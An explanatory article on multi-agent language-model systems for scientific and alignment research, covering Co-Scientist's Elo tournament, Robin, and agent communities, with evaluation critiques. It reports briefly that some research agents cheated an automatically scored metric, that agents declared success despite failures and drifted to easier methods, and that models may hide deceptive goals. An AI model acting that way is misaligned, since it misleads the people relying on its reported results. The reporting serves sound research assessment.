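# Multi-agent language model systems for scientific and alignment research

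## What is a multi-agent research system?

A multi-agent research system is a group of AI agents that work on one research question and read some of one another's work. Each agent is a language model with access to tools such as web search or a computer for running code. The agents often have different jobs. For example, one proposes hypotheses, another looks for flaws in them, and a third runs experiments. Researchers have tried such teams in materials science, machine learning and alignment research, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from companies that build the systems and benefit when they look good.

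In early work from 2023, researchers had copies of a language model debate a question or converse in assigned roles, as in the CAMEL and AutoGen systems. In 2024, programs such as The AI Scientist attempted whole research projects. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) lists 139 public code repositories and 101 papers on AI-assisted research as of June 2026. The count includes benchmarks and software libraries as well as working agents. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists two multi-agent discovery systems that *Nature* published in 2026, one of them Google's Co-Scientist. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran teams of twelve agents for a week at a time.

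### Models, agents and roles

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Everything it can take into account at once, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own earlier writing, has to fit into its context window, which holds a fixed maximum number of tokens. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mentions a window of 200,000 tokens. The agent in charge saves its plan to a separate memory because it can no longer see text beyond that limit. Answers can also get worse as the context grows.

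An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool; ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context; the model reads the result and chooses its next step. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as an update rule. At step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ on the basis of its history $h_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the new history is

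$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t),$$

that is, the old history with the new pair appended, cut short if it no longer fits the window.

A role is the function that an agent's instructions give it. Two agents may run on the same model and differ only in a paragraph at the top of their contexts, with one instructed to propose ideas and the other to raise objections.

Suppose a multi-agent system is testing whether a small language model learns arithmetic better when it trains on easy problems first. A proposer agent searches the literature and writes a plan to train one copy of the model on problems ordered from easiest to hardest, train another on the same problems in random order, and compare their test scores. A critic agent points out that the first copy sees the hard problems last, so if the test is mostly hard problems, it may do well only because it trained on similar ones most recently.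 The critic asks for a second test made up of easy problems. An experimenter agent writes the code, trains both copies and returns the scores, and the proposer revises the hypothesis.

One agent could also do all of this, proposing, objecting and running the code within a single long context. That would be a single-agent system, however long the model thinks. Kim and colleagues still count a system as single-agent when the model criticizes its own work, because everything happens in one sequential loop. A multi-agent system has several agents, running on the same model or different ones, and at least one of them can read what another wrote. The practical difference is that the agents have separate contexts. The critic in the example sees the plan but not the long search that led to it, so it can assess the plan afresh but may not know why the proposer rejected an obvious alternative.

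*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for something that keeps a private memory from one turn to the next. Under this definition, a critic with a running scratchpad is an agent, while the same critic with no memory of earlier calls is a "module", in the same class as a tool. Two descriptions of the same system can therefore give different numbers of agents if they define the word differently.

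### Four team layouts

A system with several agents needs a layout that determines whose output each agent reads. Kim and colleagues compare four layouts. In the table, $n$ is the number of agents and $k$ is the maximum number of steps per agent. The last column gives the order of magnitude of the number of model calls. A single agent would make about $k$ calls.

| Layout | How information flows | Model calls |
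|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent works alone and sends its output to a final step that joins the outputs together | $nk$ |
| Centralised | A coordinator hands out subtasks and collects the results; the workers do not write to each other | $rnk$, for $r$ rounds of coordination |
| Decentralised | Every agent exchanges messages with every other agent | $dnk$, for $d$ rounds of discussion |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the work, and workers may also exchange a limited number of messages directly | $rnk$, plus the direct exchanges |

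The independent layout is a borderline case under the definition. In Kim and colleagues' version, no worker sees another's work, and the final step only concatenates the outputs, without voting or comparison. The researchers chose this design so that any difference from a single agent would come from working in parallel, not from agents correcting each other.

In Anthropic's centralised system, a lead agent splits up the query, creates "subagents" that search at the same time, and combines their findings. Other designs are harder to classify. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let nine agents post findings to a shared forum, with no agent in charge. Akhbari addresses this difficulty by treating a layout as two separate choices, which channels exist and who decides which channel carries the next message, because the same channels can serve a lead agent or a group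 of equals. Kim and colleagues found in experiments that the best layout depends heavily on the task.

### One answer, a vote or a debate

To judge a team one needs something to compare it with, and the usual candidates differ a good deal in strength.

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the software always takes the most probable token, the result is called a greedy answer, and it is produced in a single pass. If the software instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeated runs can give different answers. Majority voting draws several answers independently and returns the most common one. If five runs on an arithmetic problem end in 42, 42, 41, 42 and 36, the vote returns 42. When all the answers come from one model, the method is also called self-consistency. No run receives another run's output, so majority voting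 involves no communication.

In a debate, the agents answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own for one or more rounds. Voting requires answers that can be counted as the same, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but not research proposals. For free text, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recommends comparing a debating team with a different baseline, in which several drafts are written independently and one more model call reads them all and picks or merges.

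If five agents each answer a question and then revise once after reading each other's answers, they make ten model calls. When the team beats a single greedy answer, the discussion may have helped, or the gain may come simply from making ten attempts instead of one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the effects of more samples, more thinking and more agents, which such a comparison combines. In published studies that report both greedy and repeated-sampling baselines, he found that repeated sampling alone beat the greedy answer by 3.6 percentage points on average.

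Even a count of ten calls understates how much compute the debate uses. Suppose the question and each answer are the same length, and call that length one unit. An independent answer takes two units, one to read the question and one to write the answer, so ten calls take twenty. In the second round, each of the five agents also reads the other four agents' answers, which adds another twenty. The total of forty units would be enough for twenty independent answers. A fair comparison is therefore a vote over twenty samples, or a single agent allowed to think for as long as all five agents did combined.

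A comparison has matched resources when both sides may use the same amount of a given resource. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that could be matched: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples and tool uses. No experiment can hold all six equal at once, so a claim that a team of agents wins with matched resources means little until its author says which resource was matched.

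### Why use a team at all?

Builders of these systems give three reasons: division of labour, parallel search and mutual criticism.

Dividing work among agents helps because contexts are finite and instructions can conflict. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history can add more than 2,000 tokens that are irrelevant to the fault, but a separate agent can read the history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Specialized agents also do better when the job needs many tools, since an agent with twenty or more often picks the wrong one.

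But some information is lost at every handover. Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax", in which an agent has to compress what it knows into a message before another agent can use it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a software team of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. The company reports that teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and it advises developers to start with one agent. That advice deserves some weight because it runs against Anthropic's interest in selling tokens.

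Parallel search is easiest to see in tasks that split cleanly. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index, a team of agents divided up the list and found the answer, while a single agent searching one item at a time failed. It is less clear how much of this success comes from teamwork. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance, and Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". To that extent, parallel search helps because it lets a system use more tokens than a single context window could hold.

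Mutual criticism is the reason for using multiple agents that is closest to how science is supposed to work. MIT's *Need a research hypothesis?* (2024) describes SciAgents, an early system for materials science in which an "Ontologist" defined terms and the connections between them, "Scientist 1" drafted a proposal, "Scientist 2" added experiments and simulations, and a "Critic" listed weaknesses. Markus Buehler, one of its two developers, said of the agents: "They have to think differently and have different capabilities." The Critic was instructed to find fault so that the agents would not all agree that an idea was great. Yet most of the components ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 series of models, with different prompts and, for some agents, different tools. Whether these differences make the agents think differently has to be tested.

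The case for using a critic assumes that it makes different errors from the proposer. Suppose 20% of a proposer's plans contain a serious flaw, and the critic misses 30% of flaws of any kind. Then 6% of all plans go forward with an undetected flaw. If the proposer makes only the kinds of mistakes that the critic cannot detect, the figure stays at 20%, and the critic's approval makes the flawed plans look better. Agents that share a model are likely to share blind spots. Division of labour and parallel search can still help in that case, but criticism may not.

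### Alignment research and its two kinds of task

How much this matters depends on whether anything else would catch the mistake. Alignment research includes work where a bad idea will fail a test regardless of the critic's judgment, and work where no such test exists.

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem that they call "outcome-gradable", meaning that software can score success automatically. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that situation, a small, weak model labels a set of training examples, and a larger model learns from those imperfect labels. The task is to find a training method that gets the most out of the larger model anyway. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

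$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score reached} - \text{score of weak teacher}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{score of weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher gets 60% of a hidden test right, and the larger model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the larger model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A persuasive write-up cannot raise that score, but cheating can, and some of the agents found ways to cheat. Wen and colleagues point out that most of today's alignment research cannot be scored this way. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They note that public benchmarks exist for failures such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), but no benchmark settles how people should oversee work they cannot check.

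*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. Fuzziness alone causes few problems, because people can judge some things reliably without clear criteria, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are more troublesome because they lack clear criteria and human judgement of them is also systematically flawed.

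Their examples come from trying to establish whether a new model is safe. If researchers build a small model with a known tendency to deceive and show that some technique detects the deception, they still don't know how well the technique would reveal whether a far more capable model is covertly pursuing its own goal. They can't find out by putting the capable model in a position to do serious harm, so they have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and then judge how far the results carry over. Work on making models more capable seldom has this difficulty, because a benchmark usually measures what the developers want to improve.

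One project can include both kinds of task. A PGR of 0.75 is a crisp result, but whether weak-to-strong training on small models resembles people supervising a superhuman model is a fuzzy question. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, in which agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret the transcript, even though the work looks like routine testing. In an automated project, the agents make many of those choices.

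## How do agents with assigned roles produce and test hypotheses?

Google's Co-Scientist divides scientific reasoning among seven kinds of agent. A scientist gives the system a research goal, and it returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments, which people then carry out. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, describe the design and their tests of it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. On the same day, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that individual researchers could use the system through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

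Google had already described the same basic design in a February 2025 preprint. The *Nature* version adds laboratory tests of drug combinations and ablation tests, in which the researchers remove or simplify one component and measure how much worse the system performs. Every agent in the published study still runs on Gemini 2.0, which was more than a year old when the paper came out. Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to do better in the same design.

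### From a research goal to a ranked list

The *Nature* paper uses amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, as its running example. The scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex could cause the disease. Phosphorylation here is the attachment of phosphate groups to the complex's proteins, and the complex is a gateway through which molecules enter and leave the nucleus of a cell.

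A research goal can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers, and it may include practical limits such as the techniques a laboratory has available. Co-Scientist first turns the goal into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal, be plausible, new and testable, and not enable harmful research. The agents apply these criteria throughout the run, so misreading the goal would affect all the later work.

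The Supervisor agent splits the work into tasks and queues them. Other agents take tasks from the queue as computing capacity becomes free, so one agent can review a hypothesis while another writes the next. Periodically, the Supervisor counts the hypotheses, checks how many still need a review, and compares how well new ideas and refinements of old ones are doing. It uses these figures to decide which agents should run more often and when to stop. It also saves the figures to a memory outside any agent's context, so the system can restart after a failure.

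The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It may search the web for papers and build on a summary of them, or simulate a debate among several experts, all played by the model. It may also list intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true. For the ALS goal, it might propose that an overactive enzyme attaches too many phosphate groups to the pore proteins, the pores begin to leak, and the nerve cells die.

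The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first reviews each idea quickly, without any search, and discards those that are obviously flawed or old. It then looks up the relevant papers and gives the remaining ideas a full review. In a third type of review, "deep verification", the agent breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately. The hypothesis above assumes that the enzyme is overactive in people with ALS, that extra phosphate makes the pores leak, and that leaking pores kill nerve cells. The hypothesis fails if extra phosphate does not make the pores leak, but if the only error is an unsuitable dose in the proposed experiment, another agent can fix it later.

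Two further reviews are more speculative. In one, the Reflection agent looks for odd experimental findings that the hypothesis would explain better than existing theories do. This search often finds nothing, as in the ALS example. In the other, the agent simulates the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step and notes what might fail. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this simulation assumes the best language models may have learned enough about how the world works to predict scientific phenomena.

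Reviewed hypotheses go to the Ranking agent, which compares them in pairs. The Proximity agent calculates how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can remove duplicates and pair close ones for comparison. Without this step, twenty rewordings of the enzyme hypothesis could crowd out the others.

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It may combine two, simplify one to make it easier to test, use the literature to fill a gap in the reasoning, or deliberately move away from the current favourites. Each revision enters the ranking as a separate hypothesis and leaves the original unchanged, so a bad revision cannot replace a good one.

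Finally, the Meta-review agent reads the reviews and the arguments from the pairwise comparisons, and summarizes the points that keep coming up. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. If the goal were to find an existing drug for ALS, the reviewer might find in 90% of its reviews that the candidate cannot pass from the blood into the brain. The summary would then include a reminder to check this every time. The models' parameters stay the same, so the system learns only through text in the prompts. A mistaken criticism could presumably spread to the other agents in the same way.

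Scientists can change the goal, review hypotheses, or enter their own at any point in the run. The Evolution agent can combine the scientists' hypotheses with the system's. At the end, the Meta-review agent writes an overview of the leading ideas with suggested experiments, and the scientist chooses which ideas to test. In the leukaemia study described below, an expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the initial prompt, and the final review and selection took about three hours.

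### The ranking tournament

Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* calls the ranking process an "idea tournament". It uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess players. Each hypothesis has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected result of a match. If hypothesis A has rating $R_A$ and hypothesis B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A is

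$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so without draws the expected score is the probability of winning. In Co-Scientist, every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. Suppose a hypothesis rated 1,400 is compared with a new one. The exponent is $(1200 - 1400)/400 = -0.5$, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so the higher-rated hypothesis has a $1/(1 + 0.316)$, or about 76%, chance of winning.

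After the match, the rating moves according to how surprising the result was:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is the actual result and $K$ is a constant that limits how far one match can move a rating. Take $K = 32$, a common value in chess. If the favourite wins, it gains $32 \times (1 - 0.76)$, or about 8 points, and the ratings become 1,408 and 1,192. If the newcomer wins, the favourite loses about 24 points, and the ratings become 1,376 and 1,224. An upset therefore moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result.

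In Co-Scientist, the Ranking agent decides which hypothesis wins each match. For highly ranked hypotheses, it simulates a debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single comparison without a debate, which saves computation. The agent prioritises matches between similar hypotheses and matches involving new or highly ranked ones. Language models can favour whichever option they read first, and Gottweis and colleagues found that the debate format reduced this bias compared with simply asking the model to choose.

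The winner gains what the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1,200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A rating of 1,400 means that the judge has tended to prefer a hypothesis to its rivals in that tournament, but every hypothesis in it could still be false. Elo also assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single ranking. A judge might prefer A to B because A is more original, B to C because B is easier to test, and C to A because C is more plausible, and no three ratings can represent those preferences. Gottweis and colleagues accept that Elo has limitations but consider it a good proxy for relative quality.

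### Known answers, single models and expert opinion

Researchers can check the proxy using questions with known answers. GPQA is a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In the 2025 preprint, Google's researchers had Co-Scientist answer questions from GPQA's hardest subset, "diamond", and found that answers with higher Elo ratings tended to be correct more often. This supports using Elo for ranking, although an answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier to judge than a new theory of ALS.

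The ablation tests in the *Nature* paper show how well the reviewing agents tell correct answers from wrong ones. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that the reviewer scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. On GPQA, the Reflection agent reached 0.643 without web search and 0.651 with it. In a separate test on the diamond questions, feedback from the Meta-review agent raised the AUC from 0.629 to 0.634. These gains are small, and even at 0.651 the reviewer would score the wrong answer higher in roughly a third of such pairs. Meta-review feedback helped more on a dataset that the researchers built themselves, raising the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597.

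Search made a much larger difference to judgements of novelty. The researchers gave the Reflection agent ideas that were already in print, which should get low novelty scores. The agent's average score for these ideas was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. A model's judgement of whether an idea is new seems to be of little use unless the model can search. The Evolution agent's revisions also raised precision on GPQA from 70.9% to 75.4%.

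Open research goals have no answer key, so Gottweis and colleagues used the Elo rating itself as the measure of quality. They took 203 goals, mostly in biomedicine, and divided each run into ten equal periods. Hypotheses from later periods had higher ratings on average, both for the best hypothesis and for the top ten. The researchers conclude that the ideas improve as the system uses more computation, and they saw no sign of a plateau. But the agents that write the later hypotheses receive summaries of what won and lost earlier matches. The Ranking agent should therefore rate their ideas higher whether or not they are closer to the truth.

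The researchers then compared Co-Scientist with single models on 15 of these goals, which seven biomedical experts had written as hard problems from their own fields. Each expert also supplied a best-guess answer. These guesses entered a tournament with Co-Scientist's hypotheses and the outputs of five single models: two versions of Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist eventually got the highest ratings, but o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 came fairly close while using much less computation. The researchers did not equalize computation between Co-Scientist and the single models, so the result does not isolate the benefit of separate roles.

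Since Co-Scientist's own ranking system was the judge, Gottweis and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models and two versions of Gemini 2.0 to rank the outputs. All four preferred Co-Scientist's. This check removes the dependence on one judge but still relies entirely on language models.

Human experts favored Co-Scientist less clearly. For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had written them ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three single models without knowing which system had produced each. Co-Scientist came first overall, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give each system an expected average of 2.5. Co-Scientist also scored highest for novelty, at 3.64 out of 5, and for impact, at 3.09. With only 11 goals, so small a lead over random ranking is weak evidence, and Gottweis and colleagues call for larger studies to reach reliable conclusions.

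### Leukaemia, liver fibrosis and bacterial genes

All of these comparisons used single models as a control. For the laboratory tests, Gottweis and colleagues report whether Co-Scientist's ideas held up in an experiment, but they did not test ideas from a single Gemini model for comparison.

The largest laboratory test looked for existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates for AML to test in the laboratory. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish.

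Some of these ideas were not new. Binimetinib had already been tested in a clinical trial in people with AML, where it had limited effect by itself in patients who had received many earlier treatments. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease instead. The researchers therefore set a harder task, asking for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against AML. Experts chose three from the ranked list, and two of them, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on the leukaemia cells.

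The third drug, KIRA6, was more promising. The table gives its IC50, the concentration that inhibits the cells by half. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug.

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |
| TK6 | Control, not AML | 180 |

A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasize that KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a as against the control cells. It was only slightly more potent against NOMO-1 than against the control cells. HL-60 and MOLM-13 needed a higher dose than the control cells did, so the drug would harm the cells it should spare more than it harmed those two lines. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 may work best against leukaemias made up of more primitive, stem-like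 cells.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly worked better together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some drugs interfered with each other. The researchers describe all this work as a first biological check, because drugs that work in a dish often fail in patients.

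The second test concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist looked for targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, a more detailed account of the experiments, reports that two of the three recommended types of drug reduced fibrosis in organoids, small clusters of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. One of the drugs that worked, vorinostat, already has US approval as a cancer treatment.

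The third test instead checked whether Co-Scientist could reach a finding that it could not look up. A group of microbiologists had worked out, but not yet published, how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs spread among many species of bacteria. These elements can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Given a small amount of background, Co-Scientist took two days to produce a list of hypotheses. The top one matched the group's main finding that the elements can attach to the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria, which lets them enter more kinds of host.

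The match is impressive, and this is the only one of the three tests that directly supports the ranking, because the correct answer came first. But it is a single question, which the researchers chose because they knew it had an interesting answer, and deciding what to ask is a large part of a discovery. A better estimate of how often the system gets such questions right would require testing it on many unpublished findings, including dull ones and negative results.

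### When models judge models

One objection to this design is that the same language model writes the hypotheses, reviews them, and picks the winners. If Gemini favors a certain kind of explanation, it will tend both to propose it and to pick it. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, cites comparisons in which model judges frequently gave outputs higher scores than people did. Overrating every hypothesis equally would not change their order in a tournament, but overrating some more than others would distort the results, for example if the judge favors hypotheses that are longer or use familiar concepts. Similar models may well share such preferences, in which case adding more of them as judges helps little.

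Laboratory tests on cells check the hypotheses without relying on Gemini's judgment. Three of five drugs worked in the first leukaemia test, as did one of three in the harder one and two of three drug types for liver fibrosis. A system that produced only plausible nonsense would be unlikely to do this well.

The laboratory results are some evidence for the hypotheses, but weaker evidence for the tournament that ranked them. Experts chose every candidate from the system's top-ranked ideas, so they deserve some of the credit. It is also unclear how high the success rate would have been without Co-Scientist. Many drugs kill cultured cells at some dose, and an oncologist with a list of approved drugs and a search engine might also have got three out of five. To test the ranking, researchers would need to send the laboratory a mix of high-ranked and low-ranked hypotheses without telling the experimenters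 which were which. If the low-ranked drugs worked just as often, the tournament would not be helping to select drugs that work.

### Robin

Robin, the other multi-agent system that *Nature* published in 2026, uses experimental results to inform further hypotheses. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organization, built Robin to both write hypotheses and analyse data. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search and review the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses experimental results. People still do the physical laboratory work.

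*Robin* (2025), a FutureHouse preprint, describes how a system of the same name searched for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to engulf and clear away waste, and suggested drugs called ROCK inhibitors to do this. Researchers tested candidates, an agent called Finch analysed the data, and Robin used the analysis to propose the next round. This cycle led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which had the strongest effect of the compounds tested.

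Other scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. FutureHouse claims that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form on the basis of their effect on waste clearance. That makes the discovery a new connection between known facts, and the preprint attributes Robin's hypotheses to insights already in the literature. As with Co-Scientist, the evidence comes from cells and does little to show whether the drug would help a patient.

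The cycle gives Robin an advantage over a system that only ranks ideas, because an unexpected measurement can change what Robin proposes next. The cycle also makes the result depend on Finch's data analysis. Human analysts who worked on the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International. But Finch needed carefully written prompts from domain experts to give reliable results, so Robin was less autonomous than a list of its agents suggests.

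### Running the experiments as well

In machine learning, an experiment is a computer program, so agents can run experiments too. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that also writes and reviews its own papers. A Meta-Review Agent reads the draft and the reviewers' comments and chooses between "Accept" and "Refine". If it finds a serious weakness in the method or the evidence, the system revises the underlying idea and runs new experiments. Another agent then compares the new results with the best previous ones, and the loop repeats until the paper passes or the loop reaches a fixed limit. In Co-Scientist, by contrast, criticism mostly leads to more text rather than new measurements.

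Automating the practical work also creates more points at which a project can fail. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used six agents in sequence, each responsible for one stage of the research, in four attempts to produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author and used both human and AI reviewers.

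Trehan and Chopra identify six ways in which the work went wrong. Most of them are easy to picture in the arithmetic example from the previous section, where agents test whether a small model learns better if it trains on easy problems first:

- **Bias toward training data defaults.** The agent falls back on what was common in its training data. It might use an outdated software library or a standard random ordering of the problems, even though the plan calls for something else.
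- **Implementation drift.** When the planned method is difficult to run, the agent changes it little by little into something easier. The final experiment may no longer test the hypothesis.
- **Loss of memory and context.** Over a long project, the agent loses track of earlier decisions, such as which problems it had set aside for the test.
- **Overexcitement.** The agent declares success despite obvious failures, for example when neither copy of the model has learned any arithmetic.
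- **Insufficient domain intelligence.** The agent lacks the specialist knowledge needed to see that a result is implausible or that a method does not suit the problem.
- **Weak scientific taste.** The experiment runs correctly but could not have settled the question, perhaps because the problems are so easy that both copies get full marks.

Trehan and Chopra's failures are compatible with Co-Scientist's successes because they concern different stages of research. All three failed attempts broke down after the idea stage, whereas Co-Scientist leaves implementation and evaluation to professional laboratories. Overexcitement would be hard to detect in a system that stops at hypotheses, since it has no results to misreport, but it matters a great deal when the same agents run the experiment and report the results.

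The attempts used models from 2025, and newer ones are much better at long programming tasks, so three failures in four is not a reliable guide to current systems. Implementation drift and memory loss seem most likely to fade as models improve. Weak experimental design may last longer, because a program can run without errors even when the experiment addresses the wrong question. Trehan and Chopra's study also can't show whether dividing the work into six roles helped or hurt, because it covers only four attempts with one set of agents and has no controlled comparison with a single agent.

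## What do larger communities of research agents produce?

Some developers have built loose communities of agents that choose their own questions and learn what the others are doing from a shared record, such as an archive of papers, a set of chat rooms or a log of past experiments. In Co-Scientist, by contrast, a Supervisor decides which agent works next, and Trehan and Chopra's six agents worked in a fixed order. The largest communities have hundreds or thousands of agents. They produce many papers, but the papers' quality is hard to judge, partly because other language models do much of the grading.

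### Shared archives and recorded failures

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) is an early example of such a community. It gave automated "laboratories", each a team of agents with titles such as PhD, Postdoc and Professor, a preprint server where they could upload reports and search for earlier ones on similar subjects. The laboratories looked for better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The best technique from 40 papers raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. The best of 40 attempts on one test partly reflects luck, so the average gain of 3.3% on other benchmarks is a more reliable measure of the technique's value. Three laboratories sharing the server improved faster than one, but used more compute.

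AgentRxiv's laboratories shared finished reports. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a community with no central planner, whose members also share the state of their experiments as they work. Each agent first reads the shared state and works out which hypotheses look promising. Agents then form teams around those hypotheses, and the teams work in parallel. In the arithmetic example, some agents might suspect that the order of the training problems matters, and others that the model needs more varied problems. They would split into two teams without anyone assigning them.

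Other agents criticise each proposal before the experiment uses any compute. This is sensible because an objection takes only a little text, while a training run can occupy expensive chips for hours. Afterwards, the agents share the result whether or not the experiment worked. If the first team finds that easy-first ordering makes no difference, the second team can skip that experiment. Journals publish few failed experiments, so human researchers often repeat them.

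Gao and colleagues compared this community with Autoresearch, a single agent that follows one line of experiments. Both tried to improve the training of a small GPT-style language model, as measured by bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better. AutoScientists reached a target value 1.9 times as fast as Autoresearch. In a harder test, both systems started from a training recipe that was already very good. AutoScientists found seven further improvements, and the single agent found none.

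The two sides had matched experimental budgets, so the community did not succeed just by running more experiments. But it may have done more thinking, because reading the shared state and criticising proposals use tokens that the experimental budget does not include. A single agent might also have found some of the seven improvements if it had used as many tokens criticising its own plans. This matters a good deal for the question of whether several agents are better than one, though it may not matter much to a laboratory whose main cost is training runs.

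The protein results are easier to interpret. ProteinGym is a collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements, each recording how mutations change what a protein does. A prediction method ranks the mutated versions, and its score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured rankings. The agents developed a method for one of these sets, which records how strongly the coronavirus spike protein binds to ACE2, its receptor on human cells. The method beat the best existing model by 12.5%. Gao and colleagues then applied it unchanged to all 217 sets, where it beat the previous best by 6.5%. A smaller gain is expected on data the method wasn't tuned on, and a gain across so many other proteins suggests that the agents found a real improvement.

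AutoScientists reached the 74th percentile on average on BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical machine learning tasks with leaderboards. This was an improvement of 8.33% over the strongest earlier agent. Software can compute a score for every one of these tasks, so an agent can trust a report in the shared record that a change made things worse.

### Station and open-ended questions

Much of science has no such score. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested a community called Station on questions where someone has to judge whether a finding is interesting. They expected that agents might judge a result's value differently from human researchers, and that they might drift towards easy questions and then argue that these are important. They call the second problem the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight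 because the light is better there.

Station usually has six active agents. They run on different models, choose their own directions, run experiments, message each other and publish papers in an internal archive that the others can read and build on. In each "tick", the system's unit of time, every agent receives an update and responds. Each agent must write a proposal that explains why its direction is worthwhile, and commit to that direction for a fixed number of ticks. A Supervisor agent reads the proposals. It can't run experiments or publish, and it lets agents change course only in exceptional cases, such as when an essential software package is missing. Every 50 ticks, the agents stop for a "Meta Reflection", in which they respond to a prompt, such as one to assess their work as a human researcher in the field would. At the end, another agent combines the findings into a report of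 about 8,000 words.

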